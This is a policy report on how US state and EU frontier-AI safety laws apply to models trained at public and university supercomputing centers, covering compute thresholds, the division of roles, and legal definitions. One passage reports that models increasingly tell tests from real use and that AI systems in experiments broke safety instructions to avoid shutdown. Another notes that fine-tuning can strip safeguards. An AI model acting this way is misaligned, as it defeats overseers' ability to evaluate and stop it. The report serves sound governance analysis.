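# Safety Obligations for Frontier-Scale AI Training at Public and Academic Computing Centers

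## Public computing centers and the safety duties written for companies

A public computing center is a supercomputing facility funded mainly by a government or run by a university, whoever uses it. Such centers have long served physicists, climate scientists and engineers. Some now have, or are installing, machines large enough to train AI models of the general kind that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written safety duties for those who train the most capable models. They mostly had in mind a single company that pays for the chips, employs the researchers, trains the model and sells access to it. At a public center, different organizations often do these jobs, and the law has only partly settled which of them is responsible for which duties.

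### Training a large model

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network loosely modeled on the neurons of a brain. A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes model development in stages. A team first gathers data, much of it text from across the internet, then removes duplicates and filters out some of the harmful material. Next, in pre-training, the team runs the data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error whenever its output is wrong. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). Developing such a model from scratch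 costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because pre-training requires so much computation, lawmakers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, to decide which models their rules cover.

Pre-training gives a base model broad knowledge but does little to shape how it responds to people. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards it for good answers. This needs fewer chips and more human labor, and people who didn't build the base model can do it. EuroHPC JU, the European supercomputing body, describes a project at the University of Ljubljana that starts from Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Google paid for most of the computation behind the resulting model, but the university will decide how it behaves. The Slovene team continues the pre-training on more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and then fine-tunes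 the model on over 300,000 examples of instructions.

Whoever has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights on guarded servers and let customers send questions, while others publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open-weight release. Bengio and colleagues say open weights benefit research, especially for groups with little money. But a developer cannot recall the weights once they are published, outsiders can remove the safeguards more easily, and nobody can monitor what users do on their own machines.

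### What the duties are meant to prevent

Misuse is the better documented of the two dangers lawmakers had in mind. The fear is that a malicious person with modest skill could get help from a model that once required an expert. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after their own testing, they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent (a model that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

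Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it. They also noted that models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests before release could miss a dangerous ability. By July 2026, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) had found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. It cited laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The two assessments are not independent, since Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chaired the other. Much of the evidence on loss of control still comes from experiments and theory, whereas criminals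 already use AI in real cyberattacks.

Neither danger depends on who owned the machine. A model that can help someone build a weapon is equally useful to that person whether a university or a company trained it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the department's adversarial testing of AI models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and against cyberattacks on the power grid. The department also owns some of the largest public machines on which scientists train models.

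### Four kinds of public center

A contractor, UChicago Argonne, LLC, runs Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago. The laboratory is a federally funded research and development center, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* defines as a facility that the government pays for and a university, another nonprofit or an industrial firm operates. Sixteen of the department's 17 laboratories take this form. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the government sets the research objectives and exercises the controls needed for security, safety and the prudent use of public money, while the contractor carries out the daily work. Either party could plausibly be responsible for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

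Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* announced two machines, Equinox with 10,000 advanced NVIDIA chips and Solstice with 100,000, and listed training new frontier models for open science among their uses. Solstice's chip count is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give for pre-training at leading developers. Argonne's staff already train language models. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AuroraGPT* describes a project that uses the laboratory's existing supercomputers to build scientific models with between 8 billion and 400 billion or more parameters (essentially the weights).

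A university cluster is legally simpler. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (2025) is a unit of the University of Texas at Austin, overseen by the university's vice president for research, so a regulator who wanted to hold someone responsible for the cluster would contact the university.

Empire AI, in New York, is a consortium of ten universities and research institutions, including Columbia, Cornell and the state and city university systems. It is a nonprofit corporation with its own bylaws, the Central New York Business Journal reported. Representatives of the members meet weekly to help direct its operations, and most of them also sit on its board, according to Harrison's *Institutional member representatives*. Its second machine, a $40 million supercomputer called Beta, came fully online in August 2026 with over 300 research projects waiting. The consortium has more than $500 million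 in total public and private backing, according to the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026). A permanent facility should follow by the end of 2027. The hardware is at the University at Buffalo, but state funding allowed the consortium itself to buy it, the Central New York Business Journal reported.

In Europe, several governments are also involved. EuroHPC JU is a legal and funding entity through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together; it had procured 11 by September 2025 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). One of them, JUPITER, is at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research center. EuroHPC JU, the German federal research ministry and the science ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia bought it, and Jülich is the "hosting entity" (Forschungszentrum Jülich, 2025). Researchers and companies from other countries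 apply for time on it.

### Five roles

These arrangements involve five roles: the owner of the machine, the operator who keeps it running, the funder, the team that trains the model, and the publisher who releases it. An AI company usually holds all five. Some companies rent their chips from a cloud provider, so the owner and trainer can be separate in industry too. But a company that rents still pays for the computing, employs the training team and releases the product under its own name, so a regulator can easily find it.

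| Role | AI company | AuroraGPT at Argonne | University project on Empire AI Beta | TildeLM on JUPITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | The company, or a cloud firm | US Department of Energy | Empire AI consortium | EuroHPC JU and two German ministries, the buyers |
| Operator | The company, or a cloud firm | UChicago Argonne, LLC | Empire AI, at the University at Buffalo | Forschungszentrum Jülich |
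| Funder | The company and its investors | US Department of Energy | New York State and private donors | The EU, participating countries and the German ministries |
| Training team | Company staff | Researchers from Argonne and the University of Chicago | Researchers at a member institution | Tilde |
| Publisher | The company | The team or the laboratory, if they release it | The researchers or their institution, if they release it | Tilde |

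TildeLM, in the last column, is a language model from Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company. Tilde (2025) trained the base model on 2 trillion tokens. It received another 140,000 GPU hours on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, and 1.2 million on JUPITER for fine-tuning, and planned to publish the tuned models itself. Tilde, a private company, therefore took the last two roles, while public bodies in two countries supplied machines for the same model. A rule that bound the host center, meaning the center whose machine a team trains on, would have to specify one of the two centers or cover both.

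Sometimes several organizations share a single role. OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a model project shared by 20 research institutions, companies and computing centers. Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads it. The operator can be a business even when the purpose is public. A commercial cloud firm helps Ai2, a nonprofit institute, deploy and manage the cluster for its National Science Foundation project.

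A public project may also train its model without a public computer. Genesis-Science-1 is an open-weight model for scientists and part of the Genesis Mission, the U.S. Department of Energy's national program of AI for science. Under the plan in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*, the company secures the computing power and trains, evaluates and releases the model. Scientists at the national laboratories supply data, design evaluations and validate the results. Yet the department presents Genesis-Science-1 as its own first open-weight model. If the model later proved dangerous, the department and the company could each blame work that the other had done.

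The split is not universal. A researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, trained a medical language model on the university's own cluster, using about 68 billion tokens from clinical notes, radiology reports and published papers, according to UCSF's *Infrastructure Success Stories*. The university owned and operated the cluster and employed the researcher, much as a company would. But the training set was about a thirtieth the size of Tilde's, and the hard cases involve larger models, which few universities can afford to train alone.

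### The standard package of company duties

Companies first wrote these duties for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count twelve that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily. California and New York have since turned the practice into law for models above a very high training-compute threshold, and they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows how similar the two statutes have become.

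A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. It is meant to define the danger signs and the responses to them before anyone is under pressure to release a model. In New York, a large developer must publish its framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. The pre-release risk assessment applies the framework to a particular model while the developer can still withhold it. Because a model can also pose risks when the developer's own staff use it before release, large developers in New York must send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

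The transparency report gives outsiders a record they can use to hold the developer accountable. Every covered developer states the model's intended uses and release date, and large developers also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Protecting the weights prevents a thief or disloyal employee from stealing an unreleased model and gaining the ability to remove its safeguards.

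Incident reporting lets officials learn of a serious failure soon enough to warn others or step in. New York requires a report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while California allows 15 days. Whistleblower protection is meant to let employees report a danger without losing their jobs; of the two laws, only California's includes it. An outside audit has someone with no stake in the release check the developer's claims. Both statutes stop somewhat short of requiring one, since a large developer's framework need only describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards.

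Each duty requires some power to carry it out. Only a body that controls the storage can secure the weights, only an employer can promise not to retaliate, and a risk assessment is worth little unless the assessor can stop the release. In a company, one chief executive has all of these powers. The laws each assign the duties to a single role. California and New York assign them to the "person" who trains the model or starts to, while the EU's AI Act assigns them to the "provider", the body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Neither term naturally describes a host center. New York also exempts Empire AI and accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, without assigning their duties to anyone else. California has no such exemption.

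When different organizations operate the computer, train the model, fund the work and publish the result, it can be unclear who owes each safety duty. Suppose an intruder copies an unreleased model from a public supercomputer's storage. The operator's engineers would probably notice first, but they may not know what the model can do. The training team knows, but may work for a university in another country. The funder can refuse the next grant of computing time, but has never seen the weights. There is no publisher yet because the model hasn't been released.

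## How much computing makes a training run frontier-scale

Most of those duties begin only when a training run is large enough, and the laws measure size by training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is legally presumed to carry "systemic risk", which brings the Act's heaviest duties. California, New York and Illinois, which passed its law in July 2026, set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. According to a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. The alert cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

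A developer needs to estimate a training run's total computing before the run is finished. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer to include someone who has started training and "intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold. The duties can therefore apply from the first day of a run that will last months. The definition gives no method for counting computing, but engineers have two methods.

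### Two ways to count

The first starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter per token. Apertus, a Swiss language model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers report 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP in *Apertus* (2025).

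Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. For these, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, counts only the parameters active for each token. The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts attention at about 2% of that model's pre-training compute, though the share grows with very long training documents.

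The second method starts from the machine:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed used for training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest waiting for memory, the network or each other. Meta reported 38–43% for its Llama 3.1 models, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). For a well-tuned run, 40% is a reasonable assumption. Utilization is often lower on public machines. The 2026 version of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model reached 20–33% in measurements by Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026), partly because the host center limits the power each chip can draw. Restarts and stalls cut the effective rate by roughly another 30%.

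A host center can use the second formula without seeing the model, because its accounting records show how many chips a team used and for how long. But the result is only as accurate as the center's guess about utilization. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that the French model Lucie 7B used 574,564 chip-hours on the Jean Zay supercomputer. At 40% utilization, that would be about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The first formula, applied to the roughly 2.3 trillion tokens in the model's training corpus, gives about 10^23 FLOP. Either the chips ran far below 40% utilization or the hours covered more than the final run, and a center could not determine which from usage records alone.

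The total also depends on what counts as part of the run. The Apertus 1.5 project received 9 million chip-hours, and the logged production training of its two models used about 2 million of them. New York's definition covers the original training run and later modifications but has no rule for abandoned attempts or preliminary experiments. A developer near the threshold could therefore conclude in good faith that its run is above or below it.

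### From chips to days

Suppose a center has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and a team uses all of them at 40% utilization. The chips together perform 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run of 10^26 takes about 289 days. Alps, the Swiss supercomputer used to train Apertus, is close to this example, with 10,752 chips of almost exactly that peak speed.

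Newer chips make these times much shorter. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) derives a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass the EU line in about 28 hours and the state line in about 12 days.

Public centers grant time in chip-hours, usually after reviewing a proposal. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours on the older chips and about 2.8 million on the newer ones. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million on the older chips and about 28 million on the newer ones.

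Tilde's grant of 1.2 million hours on JUPITER was well short of all of these. If the Swiss team had spent all 9 million of its hours for Apertus 1.5 on a single run, at the utilization it measured, the total would have been between 6 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations. So at least one national project has already received about enough time to reach the EU line. The state line of 10^26 is much further off for centers with older chips. The newest part of Jean Zay supplies 12.75 million chip-hours a year to all its users together, and a run of that size would take more than five years of this supply.

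### What public centers have trained

As of December 2026, no training run at a public computing center in the United States or Europe is known to have crossed either threshold.

| Model | Host machine | Chip-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | 1.08 million | about 5 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Lucie 7B | Jean Zay, France | 0.57 million | about 10^23 | 1% |
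| Apertus 70B | Alps, Switzerland | about 6 million | 6.74 × 10^24 | 67% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, with the original run | Alps, Switzerland | nearly 8 million | 7.6–7.9 × 10^24 | 76–79% |
| Brain-imaging models, all runs | JUPITER, Germany | 0.32 million | 9.4 × 10^22 | 0.9% |
| EstLLM, further training only | LUMI, Finland | 0.01 million | 2.3 × 10^21 | 0.02% |

The figures for the first Apertus and the brain-imaging models are the developers' own, and the others are estimates from the two formulas. BLOOM is included for historical comparison. It had 176 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Apertus, and was trained on 384 chips for three and a half months, according to *BLOOM* (2022). Apertus took more than ten times as much computing three years later, mostly because it was trained on far more text.

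The Apertus 1.5 row shows how a public model can approach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in stages. The team trained the 2025 model on 2 trillion more tokens. The first formula gives 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP for this added training. The speeds Xu and colleagues recorded give about 1.1 × 10^24, because they include the computation for attention over very long documents. Another round of training twice that size would bring the model's total past 10^25.

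Sharing a computing center also limits training runs. The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of those in Alps. For roughly two weeks, another project needed the entire machine, so the team trained at night and on weekends.

The entry for JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine, is a group of scientific models that learn from images of brain tissue. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) gives a combined computing total for all of its pre-training, so each run used even less. Most of the work at the US national laboratories is similarly specialized. The US Department of Energy's *ModCon* (2026) lists 16 early model teams, on subjects such as fusion, the power grid and particle accelerators. Genesis-Science-1 is more general, but Arcee AI will not train it on a public machine. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* lists a technical report as part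 of the planned release, which may let outsiders calculate how much computing the training used.

### The machines now arriving

Whether training runs at public centers stay below the thresholds depends increasingly on how the centers divide their machines among users. The next table shows how long each machine would take to reach the thresholds if one team had the whole machine and ran it at 40% utilization. It assumes 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip for the two Argonne systems and 10^15 for the others.

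| Machine | AI chips | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne (announced) | 100,000 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Equinox, Argonne (announced) | 10,000 | 12 | 116 |
| JUPITER, Jülich | about 24,000 | 12 | 121 |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 27 | 269 |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 53 | 531 |
| Jean Zay, newest partition | 1,456 | 199 | 1,987 |

Solstice and Equinox are "still in early stages of development", according to *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing facility (ALCF). Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Lux, built with AMD, is the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, as Amir (2026) reported in November in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Los Alamos expects to fully deploy two machines, Mission and Vision, in 2027 and 2028. Both will use Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that follows the GB200's generation, according to NNSA (2026), the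 US nuclear weapons agency. *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026) reports that Horizon in Texas, the country's largest university machine, opened to its first users in November.

No center would normally give one team a whole machine, but a team could cross both the state and EU thresholds with an ordinary share of a public supercomputer like Solstice. Running all year, Solstice would supply about 876 million chip-hours. Performing 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million, so roughly 3% of the machine's annual time would be enough to cross the state threshold, and about 0.3% would be enough to cross the EU's.

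In June 2026 the Commission picked a consortium named EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The competition was for a model with more than 400 billion parameters (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). If a model of that size used every parameter for every token, its training would pass 10^25 operations after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than a third of the number Apertus was trained on. But EuroHPC JU (2026) suggested a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the model used a tenth of them, it would take about 42 trillion tokens to pass 10^25.

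The size of the prize is a better guide. A grant-listing site, Granted AI, describes it as up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total capacity for a year, the largest such award to a European AI project. JUPITER can supply about 210 million chip-hours a year. 2.5% of that is about 5 million, while reaching the EU line of 10^25 takes about 7 million on the same chips. EuroHPC's capacity also includes other machines, such as LUMI, which has 11,912 older, slower chips according to *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025). If the listing is right, EUROPA could be the first run at public centers to reach 10^25, though at the utilization the Swiss team measured it would probably fall short.

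Private companies work on a much larger scale. In September 2026 SpaceXAI had roughly 780,000 AI chips and planned to add another 660,000 by the end of the year, bringing the total to nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). Solstice would have about 7% as many. Even if all of SpaceXAI's chips were of the older type, a training run that used all of them would pass 10^26 operations in about two days.

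The performance of companies' leading AI supercomputers grew 2.7-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025, while that of leading government and university machines grew 1.9-fold, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study linked to the research group Epoch AI. By the end of that period, the largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the performance of the largest private one, xAI's Colossus. At those growth rates, the performance of the leading public machine relative to the leading private one falls by about 30% each year. The legal thresholds are fixed, however, so a center can fall further behind industry and still cross them.

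### Cases where the count misleads

A university that used a modest cluster to fine-tune an open-weight model whose original training passed 10^26 operations would add very little computing of its own. *EstLLM* (2026), for example, describes training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 47.9 billion more tokens to improve its Estonian. This took about 10,600 chip-hours and added roughly 0.3% to the computing already used to train the model.

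New York's text counts the computing for the original run plus any fine-tuning or other material modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the university's version is a frontier model. It is less clear whether the university is a frontier developer, because that definition also refers to the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". Read literally, this means the university's own computing, which is far below the threshold. A regulator could argue that whoever trains the final version should be treated as having used the combined total. The literal reading seems more sensible, because the broader one would make anyone who modified such a model on a few chips a frontier developer.

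The Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act avoid most of this problem. Someone who modifies another organization's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Few universities could reach a third of 10^25 floating-point operations by fine-tuning. But a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and the person who did it would stay below the threshold.

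Distillation raises the opposite difficulty. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" and gains some of its abilities with much less computing. If the student has new weights, its count starts at zero and excludes the teacher's training. *ÜberWeb* lists Llama-3.2-1B at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, although Meta trained it partly on the outputs of larger Llama models. Some of this inheritance may be accidental. Apertus 1.5 sometimes generates text naming another company as its maker, and Xu and colleagues suspect that its training data included text written by other models.

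Computing is only loosely linked to danger even for ordinary models, and these cases weaken the link further. The first 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took almost nine times as much computing to train as the 8-billion-parameter one, but on a test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons it scored 54.9% to the smaller model's 51.4%. A multiple-choice test is a poor measure of whether a model could guide someone through building a weapon, so the true difference may be larger. Although it was below the EU line, the Swiss team still tested the candidates for version 1.5 for help with weapons before release, using copies from which it had removed the tendency to refuse. A serious finding could have blocked the release.

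The case for a compute threshold is mostly practical. A developer can calculate a run's compute from the training plan, and the host center can check it against the allocation request, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. A high threshold also spares the great majority of academic projects any paperwork, but it misses some small models that deserve attention.

The drawback of relying on a computing threshold could be most serious in biology. A model with 10 billion parameters, trained on a trillion letters of genetic sequence, would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.6% of the EU threshold and about 42,000 chip-hours on the older chips, a small request at any large public center. New York's law would probably not cover such a model at any size, because it defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data and designed for general use. One of the 16 national-laboratory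 teams already works on biological systems. A harmless model of crop genes and a hazardous model of human viruses could need the same amount of computing, so telling them apart would require looking at the training data.

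## Which public and academic bodies the US state laws cover

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the duties depend on what kind of body trained the model. If Stanford and the University of California trained identical models, California's law might apply only to Stanford.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027. SB 315's safety-framework and audit duties start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

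The three texts share most of their wording. A "frontier developer" is a person who trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Every frontier developer must provide a basic transparency report and incident reports, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois protects whistleblowers, as California does. Only large developers must have a safety framework, and only Illinois also requires them to have a yearly independent audit.

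In all three laws, the duty to report critical safety incidents covers unauthorized access to a model's weights only if the access results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copied an unreleased model from a public supercomputer, nobody would have to report the theft under these laws until someone was hurt as a result.

### Who counts as a "person"

New York and Illinois define "person" with nearly the same list: individuals, firms, partnerships, joint ventures, corporations, limited liability companies, associations, committees and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". The word "other" implies that everything earlier in the list is nongovernmental too, so being legally a corporation doesn't make a state university a person. The University of Illinois and the State University of New York could therefore train a model of any size without becoming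 frontier developers in their own states. The same applies to the US Department of Energy.

A host center that only supplies the machine hasn't trained anything, so none of the three laws applies to it in that role. This is less certain when a private university's computing staff work with an outside team for months on a large training run. A regulator could treat the two as one developer, either as a joint venture or as a group acting in concert. The statutes have no rule for dividing the duties between them.

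The list also includes individuals, so it could be read to make a professor at a public university a frontier developer for work done on the university's behalf. That reading is strained, but the text doesn't rule it out, and a cautious university lawyer might want the state to confirm that the professor isn't covered.

### California and its public university

SB 53 uses "person" in the same places but doesn't define it. This makes no difference for Stanford, a private institution, but it leaves unclear whether the University of California (UC) counts as a "person". California courts would approach that question through older cases about other statutes.

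The usual starting point is the California Supreme Court's decision in *Wells v. One2One Learning* (2006). Students and parents had sued several online charter schools, the companies operating them and the local school districts, alleging that they collected state money for teaching they never provided. The court held that the charter schools and their private operators were "persons" under the state's False Claims Act, but that the school districts were not.

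The court relied on a traditional rule that general words in a statute don't include government agencies unless the legislature expressly says so. Courts have sometimes made an exception where applying the statute to a public body wouldn't interfere with its sovereign powers, meaning its powers as a government. The exception didn't help the plaintiffs in *Wells* because the False Claims Act's list of persons used only terms that usually refer to private bodies, and legislators had deleted public agencies from an early draft. The court also thought triple damages would take money from public education, a core function of the state.

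UC has argued before that a state law did not cover it, and lost. A couple who had borrowed from the university against their Texas oil royalties sued, saying the loan's terms broke California's limits on interest, which applied to any "person, company, association or corporation". In *Regents of University of California v. Superior Court*, Chief Justice Wright (1976) held that the limits also bound the university, because it was investing its endowment as a private university or company would.

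UC cannot rely on its constitutional status alone to avoid SB 53. Under the *California Constitution*, a corporation called the Regents runs UC as a public trust, and the legislature has only limited control over it. In *San Francisco Labor Council v. Regents of University of California* (1980), Justice Clark struck down a law on the wages UC paid, but explained that the state may still apply general health, safety and welfare rules to UC if they also govern private bodies. SB 53 appears to be such a rule. Clark also noted that usury laws had applied to UC because it was autonomous, "unlike other state agencies". The California State University lacks that constitutional independence, so it probably has a stronger claim to be outside SB 53 than UC does.

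The most recent major case favors UC. In *Stone v. Alameda Health System* (2024), two hospital workers sued a public hospital authority over missed meal breaks and unpaid wages. Justice Corrigan wrote for a unanimous court that the exception about sovereign powers can't override other signs that the legislature meant to exclude public bodies. The Law360 article *Calif. Ruling May Shield Public Employers From Labor Claims*, written by employment lawyers, suggested that the court "may have eviscerated" the exception.

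SB 53 contains several such signs. Two weigh against covering public bodies: the act names the University of California, national laboratories and federal government entities in other provisions, so its drafters knew how to mention public bodies, and its findings refer mainly to companies and industry. In favor of coverage, courts must construe the act liberally, and it has no list of private bodies like the ones that decided *Wells* and *Stone*. Its fines, at most $1 million per violation, also threaten a public budget much less than triple damages would.

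Whether SB 53 covers UC would depend largely on how a court described the activity. Private universities and companies also train models, so a large training run resembles the endowment loan. But Wright distinguished the university's investments from its educational decisions, and publishing a research model seems closer to an educational decision. It seems slightly more likely that UC is excluded, since the default rule leaves public bodies out and nothing in SB 53 expressly includes them, but it would be unwise for UC to rely on that.

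SB 53's whistleblower rules also pose a problem because they are in California's Labor Code, which has its own definition of "person" that Corrigan read as excluding public employers. The rules take their definition of "frontier developer" from a different code, so a court could conceivably hold that UC is a frontier developer for incident reporting but not for whistleblower protection. UC's staff would still have the state's older, more general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

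### New York's two exceptions

New York is the only one of the three states that explicitly exempts academic work. Its first exception covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they engage in academic research on AI models. Since public universities already fall outside the definition of "person", the exception matters mainly for private ones such as Cornell, Columbia and New York University.

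The exception depends on the activity. If Cornell trained a model to study how language models learn, the act wouldn't apply to that work. But if it then sold access to the model, the sales would be hard to describe as academic research, and the act's duties would apply.

The exception is harder to apply in some common cases. Suppose Cornell's chemists train a large general-purpose model to get a better research assistant. Their research is academic, but it is about chemistry, and the exception is for research "regarding artificial intelligence models". Building the model could count as research on AI under a generous reading, but under a strict one the chemists are only using AI as a tool.

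The other case is the publication of a model's weights. Researchers ordinarily publish what they make so that others can check it, which suggests that releasing the weights is part of the research. But a release also makes the model available to people with no academic purpose, and the New York State Senate's text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. The office that will administer the act can issue rules, and a rule on open-weight releases would help universities more than any other clarification.

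The second exception covers the Empire AI consortium and a related institute, both defined in another state law. It has no "to the extent" clause, so the consortium is exempt whatever it does, including training a commercial model. But the exception names the consortium rather than its members, which would normally do the training. A Cornell team using Empire AI's Beta supercomputer would rely on the college exception. A member that isn't an accredited college would have to argue that its training run counted as the consortium's.

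A private university outside the state gets neither exception. The act applies to frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in New York, so it would cover one that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put online for New Yorkers to download. MIT could object that the US Constitution limits a state's power to favor its own institutions over out-of-state competitors. That argument has some force, but the exception is for research, and MIT would have to show that the exception burdens interstate commerce.

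New York's exception also gives its own universities only limited protection, because California and Illinois have no equivalent and a model on a public download site is available in all three states. If Cornell published a model's weights, it could be exempt under New York's law and still have to file an incident report in California. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers will release their models in those states and nationwide.

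### A narrower concession in Illinois

The Illinois law as enacted has no exception for academic institutions, so Northwestern University or the University of Chicago would qualify as a frontier developer on the same terms as a company.

Illinois makes one small allowance for research in its definition of "deploy". In California and New York, sharing a model with someone mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. Illinois adds "researching" to those purposes. Because deployment triggers the transparency report, Northwestern could share a frontier model with scientists at other universities without publishing a report. It would still have to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. An open-weight release would be hard to fit within the allowance because anyone can download the model for any purpose. A license limited to research might help, provided the university enforced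 it.

Illinois legislators also left open who counts as the developer when a university modifies someone else's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed in May, proposed two sentences on this that are not in the enacted law. The first would have provided that the original developer is not the developer of a version that an unaffiliated person has modified. The second would have made the person who modified the model a frontier developer only if they met the definition with respect to the new version.

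The omission matters because Illinois also dropped the phrase "has used, or intends to use", which helps a university in California or New York argue that only its own computing counts. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A university that fine-tuned a very large open model for a few days could still argue that its own training used far less computing power than that, but the argument is weaker in Illinois than in the other two states.

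### How the $500 million test works for nonprofits

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. None of the three laws requires a profit or limits the test to revenue from AI.

California's legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Revenue is a reasonable sign of whether an AI company can afford a safety team, but a poor one for a university. Stanford, Cornell and MIT each take in billions of dollars a year from sources such as tuition, research grants and gifts, so each would be a large developer even if its AI project consisted of five researchers with a grant of computing time.

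The revenue test makes the opposite error for small nonprofits, leaving out some that could train at frontier scale. A laboratory with a $20 million budget couldn't ordinarily buy enough computing to reach 10^26 FLOP, but a public center could donate the computing time. The run would take 28 million to 69 million chip-hours, worth $56 million to $138 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Even if the donated time counted as revenue, the laboratory would remain well below the $500 million threshold.

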